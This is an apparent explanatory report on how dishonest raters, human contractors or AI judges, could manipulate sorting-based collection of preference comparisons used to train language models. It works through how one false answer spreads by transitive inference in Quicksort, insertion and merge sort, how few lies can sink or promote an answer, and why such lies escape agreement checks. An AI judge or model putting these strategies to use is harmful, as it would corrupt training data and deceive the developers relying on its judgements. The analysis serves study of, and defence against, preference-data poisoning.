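# Targeted manipulation of sorting-based preference collection by dishonest raters

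## How does sorting turn a few comparisons into a full ranking?

Developers train language models partly on judgements of quality. After a model has learned to write from a large body of text, a rater records which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer the rater chose. The rater may be a person, often a paid contractor, or another language model, called an AI judge. Each judgement costs money in either case, so a developer who wants many answers ranked has a reason to use fewer judgements.

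Sorting algorithms, which computers use to put lists in order, can produce a full ranking without a rater comparing every pair. The algorithm chooses each new pair based on earlier answers, and software fills in the pairs that no rater sees. If A beat B and B beat C, the software records that A beats C. This step, called transitive inference, reduces the number of comparisons raters have to make, but it also lets a false answer about B, whether a mistake or a lie, affect the results for pairs nobody looked at. No published study appears to have tested how far a dishonest rater could exploit this in a complete pipeline, from sorting to the trained model. The evidence therefore has to come from the theory of sorting, attacks on other kinds of ranking, and experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupt training data.

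### What developers do with comparisons

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual reason for collecting comparisons. Qualities such as politeness or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer that a model could copy, and people find it much easier to choose between two replies than to write an ideal one from scratch. In one of their examples, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, the other answers Cyril Ramaphosa with a warning that this may have changed, and the rater prefers the second. The dataset stores the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice.

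Such judgements are noisy even when everyone is honest. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Most methods therefore treat a comparison as a weighted coin toss. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual choice, every item has a hidden score s, and the chance that one item beats another depends on the difference between their scores:

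P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A's chance rises to 73% if it leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can show how far apart two answers are but not how good either is on its own.

A reward model learns to produce these scores. Developers usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the recorded pairs to minimise −log P(winner beats loser). This loss is 0.13 if the model scores the winner two points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below. The trained reward model then takes the rater's place, scoring new answers written by the language model. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the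 language model from drifting too far from its starting version.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, begins with the same goal of high reward minus a penalty for drift, and solves for the model that would achieve it. That ideal model gives each answer y its starting probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving this for the reward gives

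r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π(y) is the probability of the answer under the trained model and π_ref(y) its probability under the starting version. Two answers to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences. What remains contains nothing but the language model's own probabilities, and developers can train on the pairs directly. Each training step makes the recorded winner more probable and the recorded loser less so, and the step is larger where the model currently ranks the two the other way round.

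Both methods take in a plain list of winners and losers. Unless the developer marks the pairs that software inferred, they look the same as the pairs that a rater judged.

### Random pairs, every pair, or a sort

A set of n items has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, which is 28 for eight items and 4,950 for a hundred. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), a study of ways to rate bias in texts, recommends comparing all pairs for almost every application if cost does not matter. Cost usually matters, and the number of pairs roughly quadruples when the number of items doubles.

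The common way to reduce the number of comparisons is to draw pairs at random and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the answers. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) describes this as the standard approach to human feedback. No question depends on an earlier answer, so the developer can prepare the whole list in advance and send it to any number of raters at once.

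Finding an exact order takes more comparisons with random pairs than with an efficient sort. When two items are adjacent in the true ranking, no chain of other comparisons can settle which is better, so a rater has to compare them directly. A ranking of a hundred items contains 99 such pairs, and random draws from the 4,950 possible pairs take a long time to include them all. *Just Sort It!* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) cites a proof that the number of random comparisons has to grow with the square of n, the number of items, even if every answer is correct. An efficient sort needs on the order of n log n comparisons.

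### Quicksort on eight items

Much of the theory relevant to dishonest raters concerns Quicksort, which Tony Hoare published in 1962. The software picks a random item as the pivot, and the rater compares every other item with it. Winners go to one side of the pivot and losers to the other. The procedure repeats on each side, with a new pivot, until no list has more than one item.

Take eight answers whose true order, best first, runs from A to H, and suppose that C comes up as the first pivot. One possible run of the sort, with a rater who answers correctly throughout, looks like this:

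| Group | Pivot | Pairs the rater judges | Pairs the software infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to H | C | C with A, B, D, E, F, G and H (7) | A and B above each of D, E, F, G and H (10) |
| A, B | A | A with B (1) | none |
| D to H | G | G with D, E, F and H (4) | D, E and F above H (3) |
| D, E, F | D | D with E and F (2) | none |
| E, F | E | E with F (1) | none |

The rater judges 15 pairs and the software infers the other 13. It infers ten of those from the first round, in which the rater compares C with each of the seven other items. Using D as a pivot yields no inferences, because D is the best of its group and there are no items above it to rank over those below. The comparisons are also spread very unevenly, with C in seven of the 15 and A and H in two each.

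With other pivots, sorting the eight items could take as few as 13 comparisons, or all 28 possible comparisons if every pivot is the best or worst of its group. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) explains how the average arises. For two items at true ranks i and j, with i the better, the stretch from one to the other contains j − i + 1 items. These items stay in the same group until one of them is chosen as a pivot. If that pivot is one of the two end items, the rater compares the two. If it lies between them, they land on opposite sides and the software infers their order. Every item in the stretch is equally likely to be chosen first, so the chance that a rater sees the pair is 2/(j − i + 1).

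For neighbours this chance is 2/2, so the rater always sees them, as the argument about random pairs says must happen. For the best and worst of eight items it is one in four, and for the best and worst of a hundred only one in fifty. Adding up the chances over all pairs gives the expected number of comparisons:

2(n+1)H_n − 4n, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

That comes to about 17 of the 28 pairs for eight items, or 60%. For a hundred items it is about 648 of 4,950, or 13%, and for a thousand about 11,000 of 499,500, or 2%. As the set grows, more of the ranking is inferred. The unseen pairs are mostly items far apart in the ranking, which an honest rater would have found easiest to compare, so the rater's time goes to the close calls.

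The averages assume that answers fit the true order. Maystre and Grossglauser prove that even without that assumption, Quicksort always finishes, never asks about the same pair twice, and with high probability still takes on the order of n log n comparisons. The answers also can't contradict one another. Once C has separated A from H, no rater compares A with H, so the data can't contain a cycle in which A beats C, C beats H and H beats A. A developer who searches for such cycles to detect dishonesty will find none in a single run of Quicksort.

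### Insertion and merging

Binary insertion builds a ranking one item at a time. Suppose seven answers are already ranked and an eighth is added. The rater first compares it with the fourth, the middle one. If the rater prefers the new answer, they compare it next with the second, the middle of the three ranked above the fourth, and then with the first or the third. These three comparisons place the new answer in one of eight possible positions, which settles its order against all seven others, four of them by inference. The middle item acts as a pivot here too, since every new item is first compared with whichever item is in the middle at the time. Ranking eight items this way takes at most 17 comparisons, and ranking a hundred takes at most 573.

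Merging combines short lists that are already in order. The rater compares the top items of two lists, and the preferred item moves to a combined list. The next item from its old list takes its place, and the process repeats until one of the lists runs out. An item preferred to the top of the other list also ranks above everything below that top item, so the rater doesn't need to compare them. Merging two lists of four takes at most seven comparisons, although there are 16 possible pairs with one item from each list.

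Human raters can merge sorted sets without much difficulty. *Learning semantic image quality for fetal ultrasound from noisy ranking annotation* (2024) proposes a scheme in which a rater first sorts small sets of ultrasound images, few enough to fit on a screen and in working memory, and then merges the sets by repeatedly picking the better of two images. *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024) describes MERGE-RANK, a merge sort for crowdsourced votes. Several people may judge the same pair until a statistical test determines the winner, and then the merge continues.

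### Who sorts, and who does not

*Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (Jang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which two technicians ranked 50 slices from brain MRI scans by how badly the patient's movement had spoiled them. The trial used TimSort, a common algorithm that combines insertion and merging. The software stored each answer, then reran the sort from the beginning until it reached a pair with no stored answer, which it showed to the rater. One technician needed 206 comparisons and the other 211, while judging every pair took 1,225. With 70 images, sorting took 310 comparisons and judging every pair took 2,415.

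Sorting did not appear to lower the quality of the rankings, though only two raters were tested. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 with sorting and 0.71 when they compared every pair. Sorting cut the more experienced rater's total time from 25 minutes to under 11, although each comparison took more than twice as long (3.2 seconds against 1.2). Jang and colleagues suspect that raters hurried less because the task was shorter. Sorting also skips many of the easy comparisons between items far apart in the ranking, which would also raise the average time per comparison.

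For sorting with AI judges, *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues, 2025) measures efficiency by counting calls to the model instead of comparisons. Quicksort's comparisons with a given pivot do not depend on each other, so software can send them to the model in batches. In Heapsort, which earlier work favoured, each comparison has to wait for the one before. With batches of two, Quicksort needed about 44% fewer calls than Heapsort. With batches of 128, it ran about 5.5 times faster on one type of graphics processor, with rankings of similar quality. Without batching, Heapsort was more efficient.

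Wisznia and colleagues also examined storing answers for reuse, which cut Bubblesort's calls by 46% on average because Bubblesort keeps repeating comparisons. Quicksort never repeats a comparison, so storing answers doesn't help it. On balance, they recommend Quicksort wherever speed matters and batching is available. Following this recommendation makes the pivot even more prominent, because every question in a batch then involves that one item.

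Their experiments concern search, however. The judges, models of 780 million to 11 billion parameters, reordered a search engine's top 100 documents to find the best ten. *BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) also concerns search. Its method has an AI judge put several documents in order in a single call, adds all the resulting pairs to a graph, and infers whatever follows by transitivity. Across 14 benchmarks, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of comparable methods while processing 25–40% less text. Researchers are therefore using transitive inference from an AI judge's answers, but these two studies apply it to search results and not to the collection of training data.

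Much of the training data for language models is collected without a sorting algorithm. In the standard pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the model produces two answers to each prompt and a rater picks one, which leaves no other comparisons to infer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked each rater to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields between six and 36 training pairs. No algorithm chose the comparisons, but the pairs still followed from one person's ranking. They were so closely related that the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, so the company kept all pairs from one prompt together in training instead.

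Quicksort would save little on lists this short. Of the comparisons needed to cover every pair, it would save on average about one of six for four answers and 15 of 36 for nine. It is more useful where many items belong on one scale, as in research on simulated robots, where the methods LiRE and SeqRank train reward models on pairs inferred from ranked lists.

Sorting may not be the best way to save comparisons. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated the ranking of 100 items with hidden true values and noisy answers, and measured how closely each method's estimates followed those values. They favor methods based on Swiss chess tournaments, pairing items with similar running scores in each round. A variant named Swiss InfoGain pairs the items whose result is hardest to predict from their current scores. With around 550 comparisons, only the Swiss methods consistently beat random pairs with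 a Bradley-Terry fit. In a second experiment, random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons, many of them repeats, to overtake Swiss InfoGain. The size of the advantage is unclear because the paper gives two figures for the number of comparisons Swiss InfoGain used, about 550 and just under 2,500. The reported saving of 86% fits the larger figure.

A Swiss tournament resembles a sort in that earlier answers decide which pairs come next, but it fits scores to the comparisons it has instead of filling in the rest by transitivity. The two researchers also tried Quicksort, awarding points to items after each round of sorting, but left it out of their charts because it did much worse. In contrast, Maystre and Grossglauser had found that sorting the items repeatedly did as well as the best rival methods on three datasets, with a tiny fraction of the computation. The two results are hard to reconcile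 without the omitted numbers. The difference may be partly due to how performance was measured, since the simulation scores methods on how well they recover the distances between items, and a single sort returns only their order.

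## How much damage does one false answer do?

Nothing in a single sort contradicts a false answer, so the answer stays in the ranking along with everything the software infers from it. The damage depends mostly on the sorting algorithm and on how far apart the two compared items really are.

### One lie among a hundred items

Suppose a rater sorts 100 answers with Quicksort. The answers are numbered by true rank, from 1 (worst) to 100 (best), and the first pivot is answer 50. The rater judges every comparison truthfully, except that they declare answer 50 better than answer 95.

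The software now puts item 95 in the lower group, with items 1 to 49. The rater sorts this group honestly, and because 95 really is better than the other 49, it finishes at the top of the group, directly below the pivot. The upper group also comes out in the right order, though without 95. From worst to best, the final ranking is

1, 2, …, 49, 95, 50, 51, …, 94, 96, …, 100

Item 95 has fallen 45 places, and items 50 to 94 have each moved up one. Because those 45 items now rank above item 95, the ranking contains 45 inversions, which are pairs in the wrong order. The rater lied about only one of these pairs. The software inferred the order of the other 44, which no rater ever sees.

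Gui and Shen prove in general that if the only false answer in a sort concerns a pivot of rank q and an item of rank i, the item lands next to the pivot on the wrong side, and the ranking contains |i − q| inversions. The proof works because the false answer doesn't make any later answer wrong. Item 95 is in the wrong group, but honest comparisons still sort that group correctly, whichever pivots are chosen. Even if 95 becomes the next pivot, the other 49 items correctly lose to it, and the sort continues with them.

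A lie can do more damage early in the sort than late. If the rater had answered the whole first round honestly, the largest remaining group would have held 50 items, and a lie in the second round could have caused at most 49 inversions. Once a group is down to two items, a lie can only swap two neighbours.

### Longer lists give each lie more leverage

A lie that someone plans in advance for one particular pair usually comes to nothing, because the pair never comes up. The chance that the rater compares the items of ranks i and j is 2/(|i − j| + 1), which for items 50 and 95 is 2/46, or about 4%. If d stands for the distance |i − j|, the average number of inversions from such a lie is

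d × 2/(d + 1) = 2d/(d + 1)

The average damage, which Gui and Shen call the single-error damage, is 1 for neighbours, 1.5 for items three places apart and 1.96 for items 45 places apart, and it never reaches 2. A lie about distant items does more damage when told, but the rater gets to tell it less often, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

If the rater judged every pair and the software inferred nothing, a false answer would cost exactly one pair. Sorting therefore less than doubles the average damage of an error in a randomly chosen pair. The total over all pairs is easy to find, because 2d/(d + 1) is the same as 2 − 2/(d + 1). Adding up the 2s for all n(n−1)/2 pairs gives n(n − 1). Adding up the terms 2/(d + 1) gives the expected number of comparisons, 2(n+1)H_n − 4n. The difference between the two sums is

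n² + 3n − 2(n+1)H_n

Multiplying this by a small error rate gives the expected number of inversions to a first approximation, which ignores the combined effect of several errors in one sort. For 100 items, the formula gives about 9,252, or 1.87 for each of the 4,950 pairs.

That average includes thousands of pairs that the rater never judges. An average sort of 100 items takes only about 648 answers, so each wrong answer that a rater actually gives causes 9,252/648 inversions, or about 14. The two ways of counting move further apart as the list grows:

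| Items | Possible pairs | Answers in an average sort | Inversions per error, averaged over all pairs | Inversions per wrong answer actually given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 17 | 1.40 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 190 | 71 | 1.63 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 648 | 1.87 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 10,986 | 1.98 | 90 |

For accidental errors, the fourth column is the fairer measure. Suppose a random 1% of answers are wrong. A rater who judges every pair of 100 items makes about 50 mistakes, each affecting one pair. A rater who sorts the items gives far fewer answers and so makes only six or seven mistakes, but these reverse about 93 pairs.

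Sorting requires fewer questions, but a dishonest rater can still lie as many times, so the last column matters more for them. A rater who risks a single lie, at a random point in the sort, reverses about 14 pairs among 100 items and 90 among 1,000, instead of one. The number is much smaller for short lists, such as the four to nine answers that OpenAI's raters ranked for InstructGPT, where it would be between 1.5 and 2.5 if Quicksort had chosen the comparisons.

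The factor of two also holds for any number of wrong answers. In *Preference-based learning to rank*, Ailon and Mohri (2010) start from a table of how someone would answer every possible question. The table can contain any errors, including cycles. They prove that Quicksort with random pivots misranks, on average, at most twice as many pairs as are wrong in the table. If only pairs of one good and one bad item count, the factor drops to one, and they prove that no method without random choices can match this.

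Their result also covers deliberate lies, but only if the table is complete before the software draws the pivots. In practice, a rater sees each question before answering it. Someone who wants to sink item 95 can lie about whichever pivot comes up first instead of waiting for a comparison with item 50. Averaged over all 100 possible first pivots, this lie pushes item 95 down about 45 places, counting no fall when the pivot is item 95 itself or one of the five better items. A lie about a pair fixed in advance causes fewer than two inversions on average, so most of the damage comes from the rater seeing the question before answering.

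### Honest mistakes fall mostly between close items

The calculations so far assume an honest mistake is equally likely for every pair. Alonso, Chassaing and colleagues make the same assumption in *Quicksort with Unreliable Comparisons*, which studies long lists where each answer is wrong at random with probability p. If p is small, sorting n items produces close to n²p inversions on average. For 100 items and a 1% error rate, that gives 100, near the 93 from the exact formula. At higher error rates, the errors overlap more. When 10% of answers are wrong, about 16% of pairs end up inverted, and when half are wrong, the output is in random order.

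The damage varies widely between sorts. When one error is expected per n comparisons, as with 100 items and a 1% error rate, the typical deviation from the average is about 65% of the average in long lists. Alonso and colleagues add, in a remark, not a theorem, that when errors are rarer, most of the damage comes from the first one. This fits the rule about early answers, since an error in a large group can involve items that are far apart.

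With errors of this kind, doubling the length of the list quadruples the number of inversions, so the average item ends up further from its true rank. An item's displacement is the number of places between its final position and its true rank. The total displacement of all items is always between one and two times the number of inversions. At a 1% error rate, the average displacement is therefore between one and two places in a list of 100 and between ten and twenty in a list of 1,000.

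Honest raters should do better, because they rarely confuse an excellent answer with a poor one. Maystre and Grossglauser turn this into a guarantee for a single sort. They begin with a bound that makes no assumption about why answers are wrong:

total displacement ≤ 2 × the sum of |i − j| over all wrong answers

The lie about items 50 and 95 reaches this limit. Item 95 moves 45 places and 45 other items move one place each, for a total of 90, which is twice the distance between the two items. If the damage from a false answer is measured by the distance between the two items compared, transitive inference at most doubles it, whether the answer was a lie or an accident.

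The second step assumes that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that hidden scores are spread evenly along the ranking, with random gaps between neighbours that average 1/λ. A larger λ means that items are closer together and harder to tell apart. The chance of a wrong answer about two items k places apart is then at most

(λ/(λ + 1))^k

With λ = 1, this limit halves with every extra place, falling to one in 1,024 for items ten places apart and about one in 35 trillion for items 45 places apart. The damage from a mistake grows only in proportion to the distance k, while its probability shrinks geometrically, so distant pairs add almost nothing to the expected total. Summed over all distances, the average displacement is at most 2λ(λ + 1) places per item, or four places when λ = 1, however long the list is.

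Maystre and Grossglauser conclude that, with high probability, the total displacement after one sort is on the order of λ²n, and no single item moves by more than the order of λ log n places. No method that compares each pair at most once can reduce the total below order n, because it gets at most one noisy answer about each pair of neighbours. In their simulations, the total grew roughly in proportion to λ, so the λ²n bound looks pessimistic for noisy raters. The limit for single items is loose on short lists. With λ = 1 and 100 items, the constant in their proof allows an item to move about 75 places.

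A dishonest rater can ignore the second step. In this model, an honest rater would almost never prefer item 50 to item 95, but a liar can give that answer as easily as any other false answer. The lie can add as many as 90 places to the total displacement, which honest mistakes alone would keep below 400 on average. Half of those 90 places fall on one item that the liar chose. The first bound still holds, but it limits the damage only to twice the distance between the two items, and the liar picks that distance.

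Random errors by honest raters also make the inferred pairs look safer than they are. Ailon's *Reconciling Real Scores with Binary Comparisons* proves that if answers are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model, Quicksort ranks any two items correctly exactly as often as a direct comparison would, whether or not the rater compares them. Suppose one item scores one point above the pivot and another scores one point below it. Each has a 73% chance of landing on the correct side. Both land correctly 53% of the time and both land incorrectly 7% of the time. Otherwise they land on the same side, and later comparisons settle their order. When the pivot separates them, the inferred order is therefore right in 53 of 60 cases, or 88%, the same rate as a direct comparison between items two points apart.

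One lie removes this protection. If the rater always places A below the pivot, the pivot separates A and B only when B lands above it, so the inferred order is wrong every time. A developer who expects inferred pairs to be as reliable as judged ones cannot see the difference in the data.

Gui and Shen also measured how much the location of errors matters, using real answers from a language model. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, to judge whether two citation records referred to the same paper, so the task was matching rather than ranking. Software can apply transitive inference here too, since if A matches B and B matches C, A must match C. The model answered 6.6% of 62,423 matching pairs wrongly. The final result contained 0.85 wrong pairs for every wrong answer in the full set when the software compared the most similar records first, and 1.37 when it first compared every record with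 a pivot record.

They then kept the number of errors for each paper the same but moved them to random pairs. The damage rose to 3.48 wrong pairs per error for the first method and 1.73 for the pivot method. The model had made few of its own mistakes on the very similar pairs that the first method relied on, whereas some of the random errors fell on those pairs. Errors placed deliberately to cause harm could presumably do more damage than random ones. The pivot method suffered less because a wrong answer about the pivot usually separates one record from its group, while a wrong answer in the middle of a long chain can split a group in half. In a group of eight matching records, the first error produces seven wrong pairs and the second produces 16.

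### In other sorts, honest answers can spread the lie

Quicksort keeps the damage of one lie within bounds because later honest answers remain harmless. Binary insertion has no such safeguard. Take items whose numbers stand for their quality, in a list that runs from worst to best, and let the rater start each search at the middle item, or the upper of the two middle items if the number is even. The list is 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, and the next item is 15. The rater falsely says that 15 is worse than 8, then answers everything else honestly:

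| New item | Rater compares it with | List afterwards | Inversions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 (lie), 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6, 15, 8, 10, 12 | 3 |
| 11 | 15, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6, 11, 15, 8, 10, 12 | 5 |
| 13 | 15, 6, 11 | 2, 4, 6, 11, 13, 15, 8, 10, 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 13, 6, 11 | 2, 4, 6, 9, 11, 13, 15, 8, 10, 12 | 9 |

Item 15 is now the middle of the list, so the rater compares item 11 with it first and truthfully answers that 11 is worse. The software therefore treats 11 as worse than everything listed after 15 too, and puts it below 8. The same happens to item 13. The rater never compares item 9 with 15, but 9 is still misplaced because the rater compares it with 13, which an honest answer had already put in the wrong place.

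In the true order of these ten items, 8 and 15 are six places apart, so the same lie in Quicksort would have caused six inversions. In binary insertion it causes nine, and the total displacement is 18 places instead of 12. The bound that Maystre and Grossglauser prove for Quicksort therefore doesn't carry over to binary insertion. The harm in this example is still limited, because only new items that belong between 8 and 15 can be misplaced, though further honest insertions in that range can keep adding inversions.

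Merging can spread a lie in a similar way. Suppose a rater sorts eight items by repeated merging, where 8 is the best item and each list runs from best to worst. The rater first orders four pairs correctly: 8, 7; 2, 1; 6, 5; and 4, 3. When merging the first two pairs, they falsely prefer 2 to 8, then answer honestly from then on. The merged list is 2, 8, 7, 1, and the other half is correctly sorted as 6, 5, 4, 3.

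In the last merge, the rater compares item 2 with 6, 5, 4 and 3, and truthfully prefers the other item each time. The second list has run out, so the software appends the first, and the final ranking is 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 8, 7, 1. The two best items finish sixth and seventh because they were behind item 2 in the first list and so were never compared in this merge. One lie has caused ten inversions among the 28 pairs, whereas in Quicksort it would have caused six.

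*Robust-Sorting and Applications to Ulam-Median* (Jaiswal, Kumar and Yadav, 2025) describes the same weakness of merge sort, in which an item that wrongly heads one list can hold back all the good items behind it. This matters for a developer who chooses a sorting algorithm only by how few comparisons it needs. Merge sort needs about 39% fewer than Quicksort, according to Maystre and Grossglauser, who tested both, but their theoretical guarantees cover only Quicksort.

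Theorists have designed sorting algorithms that limit this kind of damage, but usually for random errors. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors*, assume that each comparison is wrong with the same small probability and cannot be repeated. With high probability, their algorithm places all n items within O(log n) positions of their true ranks, the best possible guarantee under these conditions. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) builds its search trees from groups of neighbouring items, whereas binary insertion relies on a single item at each step. It also assumes random faults, so neither guarantee covers a rater who chooses where to put the errors.

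### The pivot itself barely moves

In the sort of 100 items, the lie about 50 and 95 moved the two items by very different amounts. Item 95 fell 45 places, while the pivot rose by one. The pivot's final position depends only on how many items land on each side of it, so for the first pivot,

final position = true rank + items wrongly below it − items wrongly above it

where position 1 is the lowest. One false answer changes this count by one, however far apart the two items are. If the rater lies about one item on each side, the two errors cancel and the pivot stays exactly where it belongs. No later answer can move it either, because it takes no further part in the sort.

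Even many false answers about a pivot may do more harm to other items' ranks than to the pivot's own. Jaiswal and colleagues consider a pivot whose comparisons all come out at random. Items from both ends of the ranking then land on both sides of the pivot, and the researchers estimate that roughly a quarter of the items with otherwise reliable comparisons end up in the wrong place. The pivot lands near the middle, which may be close to its true rank.

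A rater who wants to change the rank of one item therefore has the most leverage when that item is not the pivot. A single false answer can lift a poor item to just above the pivot or drop a good one to just below it, but no further. If item 50 is the first pivot, one false answer is enough to drop item 95 by 45 places, while lifting item 50 itself to the top would take 50 false answers, one about each of the better items.

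## What can a rater do who lies on purpose?

A dishonest rater can drop the best of 100 answers about 50 places by lying once, the first time that answer is compared with another. The rater needs no knowledge of sorting but has to be assigned that comparison, so much depends on how the developer divides the work. No experiment appears to have tested such an attack on a sort, so its effects have to be worked out from the rules of Quicksort, most simply by assuming that everyone else answers correctly.

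### Who lies, and what for

A strategic rater answers falsely to change the outcome. Some may act from malice because they resent the work or the company behind it. Others may want the model to share their political views, or to recommend a product whose maker pays them. A careless rater also gives false answers, but only to finish sooner and get paid, and doesn't care which answers are wrong.

A strategic rater may want to raise or lower one item in the ranking. Another could favour a feature, such as flattery or a brand name, wherever it appears in thousands of lists. A saboteur may only want to make the ranking useless.

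*Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers by their goal, knowledge and capability. Its attacker watches comparisons arrive without knowing which will come next, and can add false ones but can't alter those already recorded. A rater in a sort has less freedom, because the software picks the pairs and nobody can submit a thousand votes for a favourite. But each answer can have more influence, because the sort can use it to settle many pairs that no rater will see.

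### Sinking the best answer

As before, the 100 answers are numbered by true rank, so item 100 is the best. Quicksort compares item 100 with the first pivot unless the software has drawn item 100 as the pivot, which happens in one sort out of a hundred. If the pivot has rank q and the rater falsely prefers it, item 100 ends up directly below the pivot, 100 − q places below its true position. Every q from 1 to 99 is equally likely, so the average fall is 50 places.

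The rater gains nothing by waiting to lie. An honest answer would put item 100 in the upper group with the 99 − q other items that beat the pivot. A single later lie could then drop it by at most 99 − q places, one fewer than a lie now. A rater who doesn't know about pivots can still lie at the best moment by voting against item 100 as soon as it appears.

Each additional lie pushes the item further down, but by less than the one before. After the first lie, item 100 is in a group of worse items, and the next pivot comes from that group. A second lie moves it past about half of them. On average, the first lie moves the item down 50 places, the second 25 and the third about 12.

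Let L(m) be the average number of lies needed to reach the bottom when m other items remain in the group. One lie leaves any number of them from 0 to m − 1, with equal probability, so

L(m) = 1 + (L(0) + L(1) + … + L(m − 1))/m

with L(0) = 0. The solution is L(m) = H_m, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, and H_99 is about 5.2.

That count applies only if the software never draws item 100 as a pivot. When it does, the rater has to lie about every item left in the group, because a pivot falls just one place per lie. Including these cases raises the average to 8.4 lies. To see why, picture a rater who answers throughout as if item 100 were the worst. For an item at the end of the list, the chances of meeting each of the others add up to

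2/2 + 2/3 + … + 2/100 = 2(H_100 − 1) ≈ 8.4

comparisons on average, and in this case every answer is a lie. The final ranking has item 100 at the bottom and the other 99 in perfect order. If raters judged every pair, pushing the item that far down would take 99 lies.

Promotion works the same way. Lifting item 50 to the top takes about seven lies on average, compared with 50 if raters judge every pair.

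Most of this advantage disappears in short lists. Lifting the sixth-best of eight answers to the top takes 2.9 lies on average instead of five, and lifting the worst of four takes 2.2 instead of three. A rater who wants to favour a feature across thousands of short lists therefore gains little from the sorting itself, and the number of lists they judge matters more.

### Sharing out the work

A developer can limit any one rater's influence by assigning each comparison at random. Suppose a rater, or a group acting together, gets 5% of the comparisons and always votes against item 100. They get its comparison with the first pivot only 5% of the time. Item 100 takes part in just 8.4 comparisons on average, so they never see it in about 71% of sorts. In the remaining 29%, it falls by an average of 17 places.

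Averaged over all sorts, the fall is about five places, which follows from a simple rule:

average fall = 99 × the rater's share of the comparisons

The rule holds because a lie doesn't change how far later comparisons can move the item on average. Whether the first answer is honest or a lie, item 100 is the best of its next group, and that group is equally likely to contain any number of other items from 0 to 98. Each comparison therefore adds to the average fall in proportion to the chance that the liar is assigned it. A rater who does all the comparisons can drop the item 99 places, so a rater who does 5% of them drops it 5% as far on average.

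The same average results if the developer hands out whole sorts at random instead of single comparisons:

| What the developer assigns at random | Chance that a rater with a 5% share can lie about item 100 | Average fall when they do | Average fall over all sorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single comparisons | 29% | 17 places | 5 places |
| Whole sorts | 5% | 99 places | 5 places |

Splitting a sort among several raters prevents one person from deciding where an item ranks, but the best item still drops just as far on average. Sorting doesn't make that average drop much larger than judging every pair would. If raters judged every pair once and items were ranked by number of wins, a dishonest rater who made 5% of the judgments would lower the best item by four or five places almost every time, but would need about five lies to do it. In a sort, the same rater tells an average of 0.4 lies because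 they usually never see the item, but when they do, a single lie can lower it by many places.

Ma and colleagues prove a related result about random sampling. If a collector keeps a large enough random selection of the incoming comparisons, the share of false ones stays roughly the same, so random sampling alone doesn't filter out an attack.

These limits don't apply if one rater sorts a whole list that contains the item they care about. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT worked in a similar way, each ranking all the answers to a prompt. Raters who can choose their tasks are a greater danger than you would expect from their share of the work, because they can look for lists that contain the items they care about.

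### Does hiding the pivot help?

Hiding the pivot does little to protect a single item, since a rater can vote against that item without knowing what a pivot is. The pivot is also hard to hide. In a sort of 100 items, a rater who answers 5% of the first round's comparisons sees about five, all of which include the same item. Mixing in questions from other lists would obscure this pattern if all the items were on one topic, but answers to different prompts are easy to tell apart, so a rater would still notice the same answer to a prompt recurring.

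A saboteur who wants to spoil the whole ranking benefits more from knowing the stage of the sort. A saboteur who answers 5% of the comparisons gives about 32 answers in an average sort of 100 items. Lying in all 32 causes at most about 460 inversions, by the formula for small error rates. Lying only in the first round takes five lies. A random item is on average about 34 places from a random pivot, so those five lies cause about 170 inversions. That is more than a third of the inversions from lying every time, with less than a sixth of the lies.

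Random pivots mainly hinder attackers who have to plan ahead. Suppose someone bribes a rater to say that item 50 is better than item 95. With random pivots, this pair rarely comes up. If the software always uses the first item on the list as the pivot, and that is item 50, the pair is certain to come up and the lie causes 45 inversions. An attacker who can also influence the order of the list can do more damage by putting the second-worst item first. One lie then drops the best item 98 places.

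If a rater decides on the spot, random selection only makes the effect of a single lie uncertain. One lie might move the best item down 90 places or only two.

### A rare lie disappears in the totals

An average sort of 100 items takes 648 answers. If one rater gives all of them, the one lie that drops the best item by 50 places is 0.15% of their answers, and the 8.4 lies that send it to the bottom are 1.3%.

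At the 73% agreement rate of InstructGPT's raters, an honest rater would differ from a colleague on about 175 of the 648 comparisons. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 11. One extra disagreement, or even eight, would not stand out from this variation, so a developer who ranks raters by overall agreement would have no reason to suspect the liar.

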